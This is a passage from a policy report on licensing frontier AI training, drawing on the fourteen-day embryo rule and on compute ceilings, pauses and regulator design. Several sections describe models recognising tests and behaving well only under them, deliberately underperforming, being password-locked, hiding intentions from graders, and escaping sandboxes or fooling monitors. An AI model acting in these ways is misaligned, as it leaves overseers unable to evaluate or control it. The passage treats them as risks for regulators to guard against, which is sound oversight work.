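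A schedule based on doublings of compute leaves long gaps late in a run. Calder would reach 10²⁶ FLOP on day 23, 2 × 10²⁶ on day 46 and 4 × 10²⁶ on day 93. The final doubling would take half the run and include all of the reinforcement learning. The regulator should therefore add a hold point before reinforcement learning starts and several more during it.

Stopping training completely would leave the chips idle, which for 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour would cost $4.8 million a day. During pre-training, Calder could usually continue while testers examined a saved copy of the model, because a few more days of predicting text would add little danger. Continuing during the tests would be less wise once the model was using tools.

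Calder would also have to report incidents during training. *Certified Safe* places incident reporting after deployment, which now looks too late. The board may learn more about containment from a failed escape attempt than from weeks of successful tests, so the duty should cover attempts, and the board should have the power to reopen the authorisation.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

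*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. A developer making a safety case for training has to argue about a model that does not yet exist in its final form. OpenAI's word "continuing" helps here, because the developer can renew the argument as each checkpoint provides more evidence.

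Calder might claim in its case that reinforcement learning will not cause serious harm outside the company. Three more specific claims would support this: the sandbox will contain the model, the monitoring will catch and stop any escape, and the model is not inclined to do harm if it gets out. Calder would give evidence for each claim, such as the results of staged attacks, tests of the alarm system and the behaviour of smaller models.

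*Certified Safe* mentions a proposal to give each claim a probability and combine them. Suppose that the sandbox has a 1% chance of failing during the run, that the monitoring would then miss the escape one time in ten, and that the model would do serious harm in one undetected escape out of ten:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

The multiplication is valid only if those later figures still hold after the sandbox has failed. They may not, because a model clever enough to escape is also more likely to deceive the monitoring. If every escape led to serious harm, the risk would be one in 100. Reviewers should spend much of their time looking for anything that could defeat all the defences at once.

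Under OpenAI's guidelines, as reported by The Indian Express, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and monitor agents as they work. An alarm should alert staff and automatically pause the run before any harm occurs. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning might learn to hide its intentions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

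Several of these would make good licence conditions because an inspector can check them, either by looking at the records or by setting off the alarm to see whether the run stops. It is much harder to establish that a model is aligned, meaning it reliably acts as its developer intends. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research and that it depends heavily on containment.

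Five days before the proposal, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not intend its plan for international standards as a system for licensing or approving models. Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Under a licence, Calder could write much the same documents, but someone outside the company would decide whether they were good enough.

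### Tests that a model can recognise

While the model trains, Calder and the regulator write the requirements for its deployment. *Certified Safe* says that each requirement should be specific and testable. Together, they should cover all the important dangers. Aviation law, for example, requires an aircraft's emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs need extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32.

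Narrow requirements for AI are easy to write. If Calder's model can browse the internet on its own, the regulator might require it to obey the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid. But the regulator's main concern is whether the model could help somebody cause a catastrophe, and no list of tests can settle that. *Certified Safe* counts both writing the list and proving compliance among its "deep" challenges, which need much more work before approval could succeed.

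Even a well-chosen test has statistical limits. If Calder runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no attempt to escape, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, by the rule used for drug trials. At that rate, there would be 3,000 attempts over a million similar tasks.

This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Test scenarios often look artificial, and a model that notices this may behave unusually well or hide what it can do. Anthropic's hypothetical safety case from 2024 describes a model whose developers could not rule out that it was deliberately underperforming on capability tests.

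A model might learn to behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. People designed that deception, and an employee eventually told the regulators, but a model might learn to do something similar without anyone at Calder intending it or knowing about it.

If a model recognises a share *q* of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the others give any information. After *n* tests without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about

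3 ÷ (n × (1 − q))

If Calder's model recognises 90% of 1,000 tests, the limit rises from 0.3% to 3%. Calder would not know *q* exactly either. It could count how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, but the model might recognise other tests without mentioning them.

OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set limits above which work must stop. That is sensible, but the measure could mislead if Calder had a reason to improve its score. Training the model not to mention that it might be in a test would improve the score but make the problem harder to detect.

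OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the failures. It found that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. More realistic tests therefore help, but the best ones came from failures that had already happened. For that reason, internal use should need its own permission from the regulator and should begin with a few closely monitored users.

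### Outside checks and the final decision

Calder might also mislead the regulator, so *Certified Safe* would give officials full access to the finished model. They would repeat a sample of Calder's tests without saying in advance which ones, and gradually build their own private tests. They would also need proof that Calder had not given them a different model. Researchers have shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model to make it seem less capable until someone enters the password.

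If the model fails a requirement, Calder can retrain it or ask for permission to use it in fewer settings. Retraining means repeating much of the testing, so Calder may prefer narrower permission. The deployment card then lists the only lawful uses. It could let Calder's engineers use the model under monitoring but forbid public access.

Much of this would be familiar to a frontier developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that three companies' policies already provided for tests during training and before and after deployment. All three set conditions under which the company would stop development. The main change would be that the company no longer decided for itself whether those conditions had been met.

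### Approval without settled tests

Daniel Carpenter, one of the researchers who studied the FDA's deadlines, doubts that approval suits frontier AI in its present state. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which *Certified Safe* discusses, he and Carson Ezell argue that approval suits fields with "large samples and well-defined risks". The FDA can draw on a century of experience with harmful drugs, while a regulator of frontier AI would have little comparable data. The regulator might also base its requirements on the assumption that future accidents will resemble past ones.

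Another difficulty is that approval works best for a product that stays the same, and Calder will keep adjusting its model. *Certified Safe* would let the company make safety changes after notifying the regulator, and repeat some tests while the model stayed in use. That is practical for one change, but after twenty the model may be rather different from the one originally tested.

Supporters of approval have a partial answer. The regulator could begin with broad principles and write more exact rules as it gained experience. Carpenter and Ezell themselves see an advantage in approval, because a company that depends on a stream of new products has good reason not to antagonise the body that must approve them. This should apply strongly to AI, where models soon go out of date.

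A company deciding for itself would also lack settled tests. If nobody can tell whether Calder's model is safe, that is a weak reason to leave the decision to Calder, which profits from going ahead. But vague standards would give officials great discretion, which they might use inconsistently or to please politicians, and Calder would struggle to appeal against a refusal based mainly on their judgement.

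The objections seem strongest against a certificate declaring a finished model safe, because customers would reasonably trust it more than the evidence justified. They are weaker against a hold point during training, where the board only has to decide whether the evidence supports moving to the next stage, under known conditions and with the power to stop the run. In 2026 a regulator could make that decision tolerably well for containment, monitoring and security, but much less well for the model's hidden abilities or intentions.

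### If the regulator misses its deadline

Calder needs to know how long each decision will take, and the law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. If applications are then approved automatically, an understaffed regulator will let through some that nobody has read. If they are refused automatically, officials can avoid blame by never deciding, and Calder's chips may sit idle.

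Whether a developer may proceed when the regulator has not responded should depend on the stage. It might be acceptable to let pre-training start without a response, perhaps after sixty days, if the data centre already had its security certificate and the model was not too far beyond the last one tested. The regulator could still halt the run later, as the FDA can halt a drug trial. Reinforcement learning with tools, internal use and release should each require explicit approval, because a mistake could injure outsiders or make the model impossible to recall.

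A default refusal need not delay Calder much. Calder could submit most of its safety case for reinforcement learning during the 69 days of pre-training, then add the results from the pre-trained model. The board could also approve part of the reinforcement learning, such as the first quarter, while it examined the rest.

The law should also press the regulator to decide on time. It could require a late regulator to refund the fee and publish its reasons for the delay, and allow a court to order a decision by a fixed date without dictating the outcome. The time limit should pause only while Calder has failed to supply evidence the regulator specifically requested. Otherwise Calder could run down the time with incomplete answers, or the regulator could extend it indefinitely with new questions.

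## Fixed limits on research: the fourteen-day rule and its possible equivalents in AI

A legislature can spare a regulator some of its hardest decisions by fixing a limit that no licence can override. Britain did this for embryo research with the fourteen-day rule, which bars anyone from keeping or using a human embryo outside the body once the primitive streak appears or after fourteen days, whichever comes first.

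### How the law counts fourteen days

The 1990 Act forbids anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and it treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day fourteen, whatever the embryo looks like. An inspector can therefore enforce the limit by counting days. The count starts on the day the process of creating the embryo begins and excludes any time in frozen storage, because a frozen embryo does not develop.

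According to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, licence applicants must show that their research has clear end points and that auditable records will prove no embryo went past the limit. The researchers must then destroy the embryos.

### Where the number came from

The fourteen-day limit first appeared in the United States, in a May 1979 report by the Ethics Advisory Board of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare. The board had considered whether the federal government should fund research on human IVF. It found the research acceptable on several conditions, including that nobody sustain an embryo in the laboratory beyond the stage at which implantation in the womb is normally complete, which it put at fourteen days after fertilisation. The department never acted on the report and let the board lapse in 1980.

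Mary Warnock's committee in Britain also chose fourteen days in 1984, but based the limit mainly on the appearance of the primitive streak. Until about then, an embryo can still split into identical twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. It also has no nervous system and cannot feel pain. The committee noted that most authorities expected the streak at about fifteen days, so a limit of fourteen left a small margin.

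The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested a limit of seventeen days, when the nervous system starts to form. The British Medical Association preferred fourteen. Some groups wanted research to stop when implantation begins, about a week before the fourteen-day limit.

The Warnock report conceded that development is continuous and that there is no single biological stage after which an embryo should not be kept alive. It argued that the law nevertheless needed a precise limit to calm public anxiety. Warnock later accepted that the committee could have picked a different number of days, but thought it had to be a number anybody could count.

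Under the fourteen-day rule, people who disagreed about the moral status of embryos could all see what the law allowed and check that scientists were obeying it. The rule did not resolve their disagreement. People who believe that a person exists from fertilisation still object to research on day three, while those who think an early embryo has no moral status see no harm in research on day twenty.

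### Why it lasted

For more than thirty years the fourteen-day rule barely restricted researchers, because embryos did not survive long enough in the laboratory to reach the limit. IVF clinics routinely keep embryos alive for up to a week. After that an embryo would normally implant in the womb, for which laboratories had no good substitute.

In 2016 two teams, one at Rockefeller University in New York and the other mainly at the University of Cambridge, kept human embryos developing for 12 to 13 days without any maternal tissue. Both stopped because of the fourteen-day limit, which for the New York team came from professional guidelines, as no federal law set one. By then, those guidelines and most countries that allow embryo research had adopted the British limit.

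The fourteen-day rule has faced a serious test only since 2016. Before then it stopped nobody, so it was easy for scientists to accept. Its long life is therefore weaker evidence that scientists will accept a firm limit than its admirers sometimes claim.

### The pressure to extend it

In May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines laboratories in many countries follow, removed growing embryos past fourteen days from its list of prohibited activities. It did not propose a new limit, but called for public discussion in each country about whether to allow longer experiments.

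The bioethicists John Appleby and Annelien Bredenoord argued for a limit of twenty-eight days in a 2018 article, and the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended the same limit to the Dutch government in 2023. The body's main tissues form and the first organs begin to develop in the third and fourth weeks, and errors at this stage may cause miscarriages and birth defects. Scientists know little about this stage because few women realise so early that they are pregnant, so hospitals rarely obtain tissue from it. Researchers can learn more about development after about four weeks from tissue that women donate after terminations.

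The HFEA recommended in late 2024 that Parliament extend the limit, but did not specify a new one in its statement. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, said it was "increasingly possible" to sustain embryos beyond fourteen days. The evidence for this is still indirect. Reviews for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no published study of a human embryo grown past day fourteen, even in countries where the law might allow it. Researchers have kept monkey embryos alive to about 27 days, but the methods are unreliable and might not work for human embryos.

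The Nuffield Council on Bioethics argues that the rule now has a real drawback, because laboratories destroy embryos at fourteen days to comply with the law, whereas previously the embryos would have died anyway. It has been reviewing the rule for the government, with a citizens' summit of more than 100 people, and planned to publish its final report in autumn 2026. It said it would set out options and their consequences without arguing for any. Any change would need an act of Parliament.

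Supporters of an extension say that the fourteen-day limit was always a compromise, so a new one can replace it. Opponents answer that the public accepted embryo research because it was promised a limit, and that the promise loses its value if scientists ask to be released from it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A single extension after more than thirty years, debated openly and made by Parliament, would not be much of a betrayal. But twenty-eight days is harder to explain than fourteen was. The heart has started to beat by then, and the main argument for stopping there, that researchers can get other tissue afterwards, concerns their convenience rather than the embryo.

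### What made the limit workable

Anyone can measure the fourteen-day limit, and two inspectors with the same records will get the same answer. The limit is also tied to something people care about, because the appearance of the primitive streak marks roughly the point where an individual begins. Parliament set the limit well beyond what was then possible, so no laboratory had to abandon work in progress to comply. Because the limit is the same for everyone, no applicant can argue that a more important experiment deserves a fifteenth day, and the HFEA never has to resist such a request from a famous scientist or a rich company.

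These four properties depend on embryos all developing at roughly the same speed, which makes counting days a good way to measure development. A laboratory can't speed up that development by spending more money.

The rule is also only one of several things that people call a time limit, and each would do something quite different to AI.

| Kind of limit | When the clock starts | What happens at the end | Example from research |
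|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on an object's development | Separately for each object | Work on that object stops for good, but the laboratory may start on another | An embryo at fourteen days |
| Expiry of a licence | When the regulator grants the licence | The holder can apply to renew it | An HFEA research licence after three years |
| Moratorium | On one date for everybody | Work resumes, usually under new rules | The pause in some genetic engineering from 1974 |

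The genetic-engineering pause began when leading biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions in February 1975, and the American government issued guidelines in 1976. The pause was short partly because it covered only a few kinds of experiment in a small field where most scientists wanted agreed rules.

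The fourteen-day limit applies to each embryo separately, so a research project can last much longer. Kathy Niakan's project at the Crick Institute has continued for years under successive licences. Someone who asks for "a fourteen-day rule for AI" might mean a point at which development of each model must stop, but could easily mean a pause for the whole industry.

### A maximum length for a training run

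The most literal translation would forbid any training run to last longer than a set number of days. It would be easy to understand and would do almost nothing, because developers can train faster with more chips:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second on each chip × seconds

Calder, the invented company in the last section, planned a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that would take 93 days on 100,000 chips. If the law limited training runs to fourteen days, Calder would need about 660,000 chips to finish the same run, and somewhat more in practice because chips spend longer exchanging data as their number grows. The limit would mainly hurt developers that could not afford that many chips.

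Calder could also stop on day fourteen, save the parameters, and start training again from the saved copy, calling it a new run. The embryo rule can ignore time in a freezer because a thawed embryo is the same embryo and keeps its count. A law for AI would have to carry the count over to every model that started from the saved parameters, which would make it close to a limit on total computation.

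### A ceiling on computation

Total FLOP is a much better measure of a model's development than days are. A ceiling on total FLOP would differ from the thresholds discussed earlier because crossing it would be unlawful even with a licence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, proposed a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. The same year, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, proposed an international ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

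The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, far more than the gap between the seventeen days and fourteen days put to Warnock. Neither corresponds to anything like the primitive streak. No known change inside a model at 10²⁷ FLOP would persuade a doubtful citizen that the limit belongs there.

It would also be hard to set a ceiling ahead of what developers can do and keep it there. At the 4.6-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's median scenario, a ceiling ten times higher than the largest existing run would begin to bind after

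ln 10 ÷ ln 4.6 ≈ 1.5 years

It would take developers three years to reach a ceiling set a hundred times higher, whereas the fourteen-day limit stayed out of reach for thirty-two years after Warnock proposed it. Every leading company has already passed 10²⁴ operations, so a ceiling that low would force them to abandon work they have already paid for.

Better training methods would also let models improve under the ceiling. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency used earlier, a developer that stayed at 10²⁷ FLOP for three years could by then train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start. A ceiling on computation therefore slows progress, but it can't permanently prevent developers from reaching a capability unless legislators keep lowering it.

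A ceiling would apply equally to all developers only within the countries that adopted it. Other countries copied the fourteen-day rule largely because they gave up nothing by doing so, whereas a ceiling on AI would put its first adopter at a considerable disadvantage if rivals kept training. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a limit in the United States would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. This is right, but only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American work, and a long limit would give them time to become less dependent on it.

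### Bounds on the rate of growth

Lifland and colleagues define "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. A law can attempt this by limiting how fast models grow instead of setting an upper limit on their growth. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the first bill to do so directly was the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published as a discussion draft in late 2026.

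The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body in the US Department of Commerce, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require them to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

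Whether a bound would work depends on which of these CAISI chose to limit. Growth in capabilities is close to what people worry about, but its size depends on how it is measured. Suppose the model from the last section, which has to get twenty steps right in a row, improves over a year from 90% to 95% success at each step. A test of single steps would show an improvement of about 6%, while a test of the whole task would show success tripling from 12% to 36%. A company limited to 50% growth a year would be within its limit on the first measure and far beyond it on the second. If companies specified their own bounds, as the quoted wording suggests, they would have a strong incentive to choose the first.

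Inputs are easier to limit. The next table compares no limit, a ceiling at the size of today's largest training run, and a hypothetical CAISI rule that would let the largest run double each year. For each, it shows how long effective computation, which is computation adjusted for improvements in training methods, would take to grow a hundredfold.

| Rule | Yearly growth in the largest run | Time to a hundredfold, if methods improve threefold a year | Time to a hundredfold, if methods improve sixfold a year |
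|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.6 times | 21 months | 17 months |
| Growth bound | 2 times | 31 months | 22 months |
| Ceiling | None | 50 months | 31 months |

Each figure is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the product of the two yearly rates. The growth bound would delay the hundredfold increase by five to ten months. The ceiling would delay it longer, but by little more than a year if methods improved quickly. Methods could also improve more slowly under either rule, because developers discover some of them through large runs.

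The weakness of both rules is that they do not limit improvements in method, which AI systems may soon speed up a great deal. The clause on human oversight could therefore prove more important than the clause on growth.

The draft's limits would be less uniform than the fourteen-day rule, because CAISI could approve different bounds for different companies and change them later. Some flexibility is sensible when nobody knows the right figure, but it would bring back the bargaining that a fixed limit avoids, and the companies would know much more than CAISI about what they were bargaining over.

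Timing is another difficulty. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt work, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the trend in the table continues, the largest run would grow about tenfold in that time. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of three serious bills, but they call the delay its biggest problem.

### A waiting period between one model and the next

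Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a limit that is measured in days. The principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the main speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

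According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of fourteen days for itself and said it would delay pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The fourteen-day wait has only its length in common with the embryo rule, which requires embryologists to stop within that time, whereas Anthropic must wait at least that long before continuing.

The wait would do most when AI was speeding up research the most. If a company took *d* days to develop each model with the help of the one before, and then waited *w* days before using the new model in the same way, it could produce

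365 ÷ (d + w)

generations a year. With 180 days of development, a 90-day wait would reduce the number from about 2 to 1.4. If automation cut development to 30 days, the same wait would reduce it from 12 to 3, but a 14-day wait would still allow 8. However fast the research became, a 90-day wait would allow no more than about four generations a year.

This proposal shares more of the features that made the fourteen-day rule work than a compute ceiling does. A wait is easy to measure, and it addresses a specific fear, that models will improve faster than people can check them. It would delay developers little now if each generation takes many months, and it could apply equally to every frontier developer. Anthropic's version does not seem to have alarmed investors. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though share prices move for many reasons.

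A required wait before a new model can be used to develop its successor also has gaps that the embryo rule does not. Employees and older models could keep working on the successor during the wait, so there would be more generations than the formula suggests. The law would have to define a "new" model when developers change their models constantly, and specify whether an engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training software is using it to develop its successor. The wait doesn't limit the size of each step, so a company allowed four steps a year might take bigger ones. It would work better with a cap on how much more computation each new model may use than the last.

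A wait is useful only if someone uses the time. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants companies to spend it on better monitoring, alignment, testing and research into what happens inside models. He also suggests checkpoints, where a model that reached a defined capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before going further. A regulator would have to judge the evidence at each of these hold points.

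Representative Ro Khanna has planned a stricter law, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the country has federal safeguards (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). A ban on a method has an advantage over a ban on a level of ability, because a company knows what its own staff and software are doing. But AI already helps with ordinary programming at AI companies, so the bill would have to say how much help counts as self-improvement. Any percentage would be as debatable as the choice between fourteen and seventeen days.

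### A forbidden capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligent system.

The ban addresses people's fears more directly than any FLOP threshold, but it is much harder to apply. Before the bill was introduced, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence to include a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The House bill's definition covered AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Both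 versions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity.

A court could reach opposite verdicts on the same model under the two wordings. Leading models in 2026 already match people at a wide range of written and technical tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that the earlier definition covered products already on sale. Far fewer people would say those models surpass humans in most fields. A judge would still need to know which fields count, how many make "most", and whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* makes a similar point, that an enforceable definition would be difficult to write.

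Courts in the United States can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give fair warning, and the penalties here are severe. The Standard reports fines and up to 20 years in prison for individuals who recklessly break certain provisions, twice the maximum for breaking the fourteen-day rule. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. An AI developer may not learn that a system is illegal until it has already been trained and tested, whereas an embryologist can tell from a date whether tomorrow's work would be a crime. The restrictions on systems that could help create superintelligence would add to this uncertainty, because they might cover a good programming assistant.

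A defender of the ban could reply that uncertainty about where superintelligence begins would keep careful companies well away from it. This would probably work on large companies with cautious lawyers, but it would give prosecutors enormous discretion over which of them to charge. The ban would be fairer if the statute required a regulator to publish specific tests in advance and treated any model that passed them as forbidden, much as the 1990 Act treats the primitive streak as having appeared by day fourteen. The tests would be imperfect and need regular replacement, and they would have to be designed so that developers could not make a model fail them on purpose.

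OpenAI prefers to raise the permitted level of intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, an approach TechRadar contrasts with the permanent ban. A moving limit makes sense if safety techniques can catch up, and a permanent one if some systems will never be controllable, but nobody knows which is true. Casar does not think slowing down is enough. Common Dreams reports that after Amodei published his principles, Casar replied that the law must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

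Parliament's other bans on embryo work suggest an easier approach. Putting a human embryo in an animal is a crime at any stage of the embryo's development, so nobody has to measure how advanced it is. A statute on AI could similarly forbid particular acts at any level of capability, such as deliberately releasing a model that can copy itself to other people's computers without permission. Courts could apply such bans, but the bans would cover only part of the danger because they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

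### A pause until a regulator exists

The moratorium in the Sanders-Casar bill would apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust each year. The Standard notes that the House version counts integer as well as floating-point operations, which would stop developers from avoiding the law by training with whole numbers.

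During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. Afterwards, companies would need federal approval before deployment, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), and authorisation to develop the most advanced models, according to Tom's Guide. The pause would therefore lead into a licensing regime, while the ban on superintelligence continued.

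A pause on these terms is easy to measure at the start and affects all American developers equally. Unlike the fourteen-day rule, however, it would stop work already under way. Dozens of public models had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, so the bill would stop the main work of every leading company on the day it took effect. A sensible pause would let developers retrain a released model to correct a dangerous fault, but the bill as The Standard describes it would prevent this unless it makes an exception.

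The end of the pause is less clear than the beginning. In their summary, Sanders and Casar said it would last until the regulator was "up and running" with rules and a review process. In The Standard's account of the House bill, the department has to be "fully staffed". Few public agencies are ever fully staffed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been losing experienced reviewers after half a century. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by withholding money for salaries, while a president who wanted it to end could quickly hire people who would write weak rules. In either case, its length would depend on politics and recruitment, not directly on whether AI had become safer.

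British embryo regulation gives a rough idea of how long it takes to set up a regulator. The HFEA took over from the voluntary authority, which had already inspected laboratories for years, nine months after the 1990 Act became law, and research continued throughout. A year would be quick for a new American department, because it would have to hire specialists whom AI companies pay very well and write rules for a field with almost no settled tests.

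Supporters can say that this is why the pause is necessary. If work continued, developers might build the most dangerous systems before the department opened, as critics of the SAFE draft's 18-month delay fear. A pause would also make companies that usually lobby against regulators want one to open as soon as possible. Amodei answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. He heads a company whose business the pause would halt, so he has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the point about other countries does not depend on who makes it. The bill's sponsors recognise that point too, since the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation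 to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

If a pause lasted a year while companies kept buying chips and improving their methods on smaller models, then at the rates used above they could resume with 4.6 times as much computation and methods three times as efficient. They could then try to increase effective computation nearly fourteenfold in a single run. The pause might well reduce investment and make the jump smaller, but a statute that ends a moratorium should still limit the size of the first runs afterwards, using the kind of growth bound in the SAFE draft.

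When the Sanders-Casar bill appeared, ABC News reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. According to TechRadar, Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January. If he does, the bill would be better with a fixed limit on the pause, such as twelve months unless Congress votes to extend it. The pause might end before the rules are ready, so the bill should also require individual permission for the largest runs after that, from whatever regulator exists, even a small one.

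## Who would decide: the design of the licensing body

Even a small regulator needs somebody with the authority to refuse a licence. The HFEA gives that authority to a part-time board, most of whose members come from outside the profession. In the United States, the NRC has five full-time commissioners. In Australia, a single official, the Gene Technology Regulator, decides who may work with genetically modified organisms.

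### A board, a commission or one official

Britain's health secretary appoints the members of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority for up to three years at a time. Under the 1990 Act that created the authority, nobody who has been a doctor, worked with embryos or funded embryo research may be chair or deputy chair. People with those backgrounds must fill at least a third of the other seats, but fewer than half.

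The US president nominates and the Senate confirms the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who serve staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. Australia's Governor-General appoints the Gene Technology Regulator for three to five years, but only if most of the country's federal, state and territory governments agree.

| | HFEA | NRC | Gene Technology Regulator |
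|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for removal | Long absence, bankruptcy, unfitness | Inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance | Misbehaviour, incapacity, bankruptcy |
| Source of money | Mostly fees on fertility treatment, plus a government grant | A budget set by Congress, which the NRC mostly recovers from the industry | Government budget, with no application fees |
| Challenge to a decision | An appeals committee decides afresh, then a court hears points of law | A federal appeals court | A tribunal can decide afresh, and a court can review legality |

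These protections against removal depend heavily on politics. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner, without citing any of the statutory grounds. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Democrats criticised Trump for firing the Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law (Lima-Strong 2026, in *Transcript*). If presidents can do this, a developer that expects to lose before a commission has good reason to lobby the White House. The Australian system is harder to manipulate because several governments must approve the replacement.

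A government can also threaten a licensing body's existence. In 2010, British ministers planned to abolish the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) and divide its work among other agencies, and they dropped the plan only in 2013.

A single official can act faster than a board, which has to meet first. Speed matters when a training run has to stop, but relying on one official makes the regulator depend heavily on who is appointed. An AI statute could divide decisions between the chief executive and the board according to how easily a mistake can be undone. The chief executive could halt a run alone for a few days, and the board would then confirm or lift the order. Only the board could license the largest runs, because nobody can recall a model that has escaped or been published.

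American courts defer heavily to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on technical questions. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In Australia, an applicant can ask a tribunal to replace the regulator's decision with its own. This kind of review would be hard to use for AI, because the tribunal would need its own experts, who are scarce, and might not finish until long after the planned run. Deference is the better choice, provided the regulator must publish its reasons and keep the evidence behind them.

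The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also relies on one official, but gives that official little of the Australian protection. The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write most of the rules. The bill sets no fixed term for the Under Secretary and no grounds for removal. The Secretary would personally hold the power to suspend a dangerous model and could use it without the Under Secretary's agreement.

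A June 2026 draft would have relied on the existing CAISI and formally established it within the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, describes the later bill's weakness. An official with wide duties and no organisation behind her would depend on whatever staff the Secretary chose to provide.

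### Staff, computing and money

AISI reported in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that later became CAISI, and outside estimates put its staff at a few dozen. Calder, the invented company from the earlier example, would spend $4.8 million a day on chips. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would last about two days and AISI's annual budget about eighteen. A regulator doesn't need to match Calder's spending, because testing a model takes far less computing than training it, but neither institute could license frontier training runs at its present size.

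The licensing body's workload could grow quickly. The NRC's average design certification takes about 100 person-years of work, which would occupy roughly all of AISI's technical staff for a year.

Suppose an AI review needed only ten specialists for three months, or 2.5 years of one person's work. Reviewing all of the 68 or so models a year in Epoch AI's median forecast would take

68 × 2.5 = 170 staff-years

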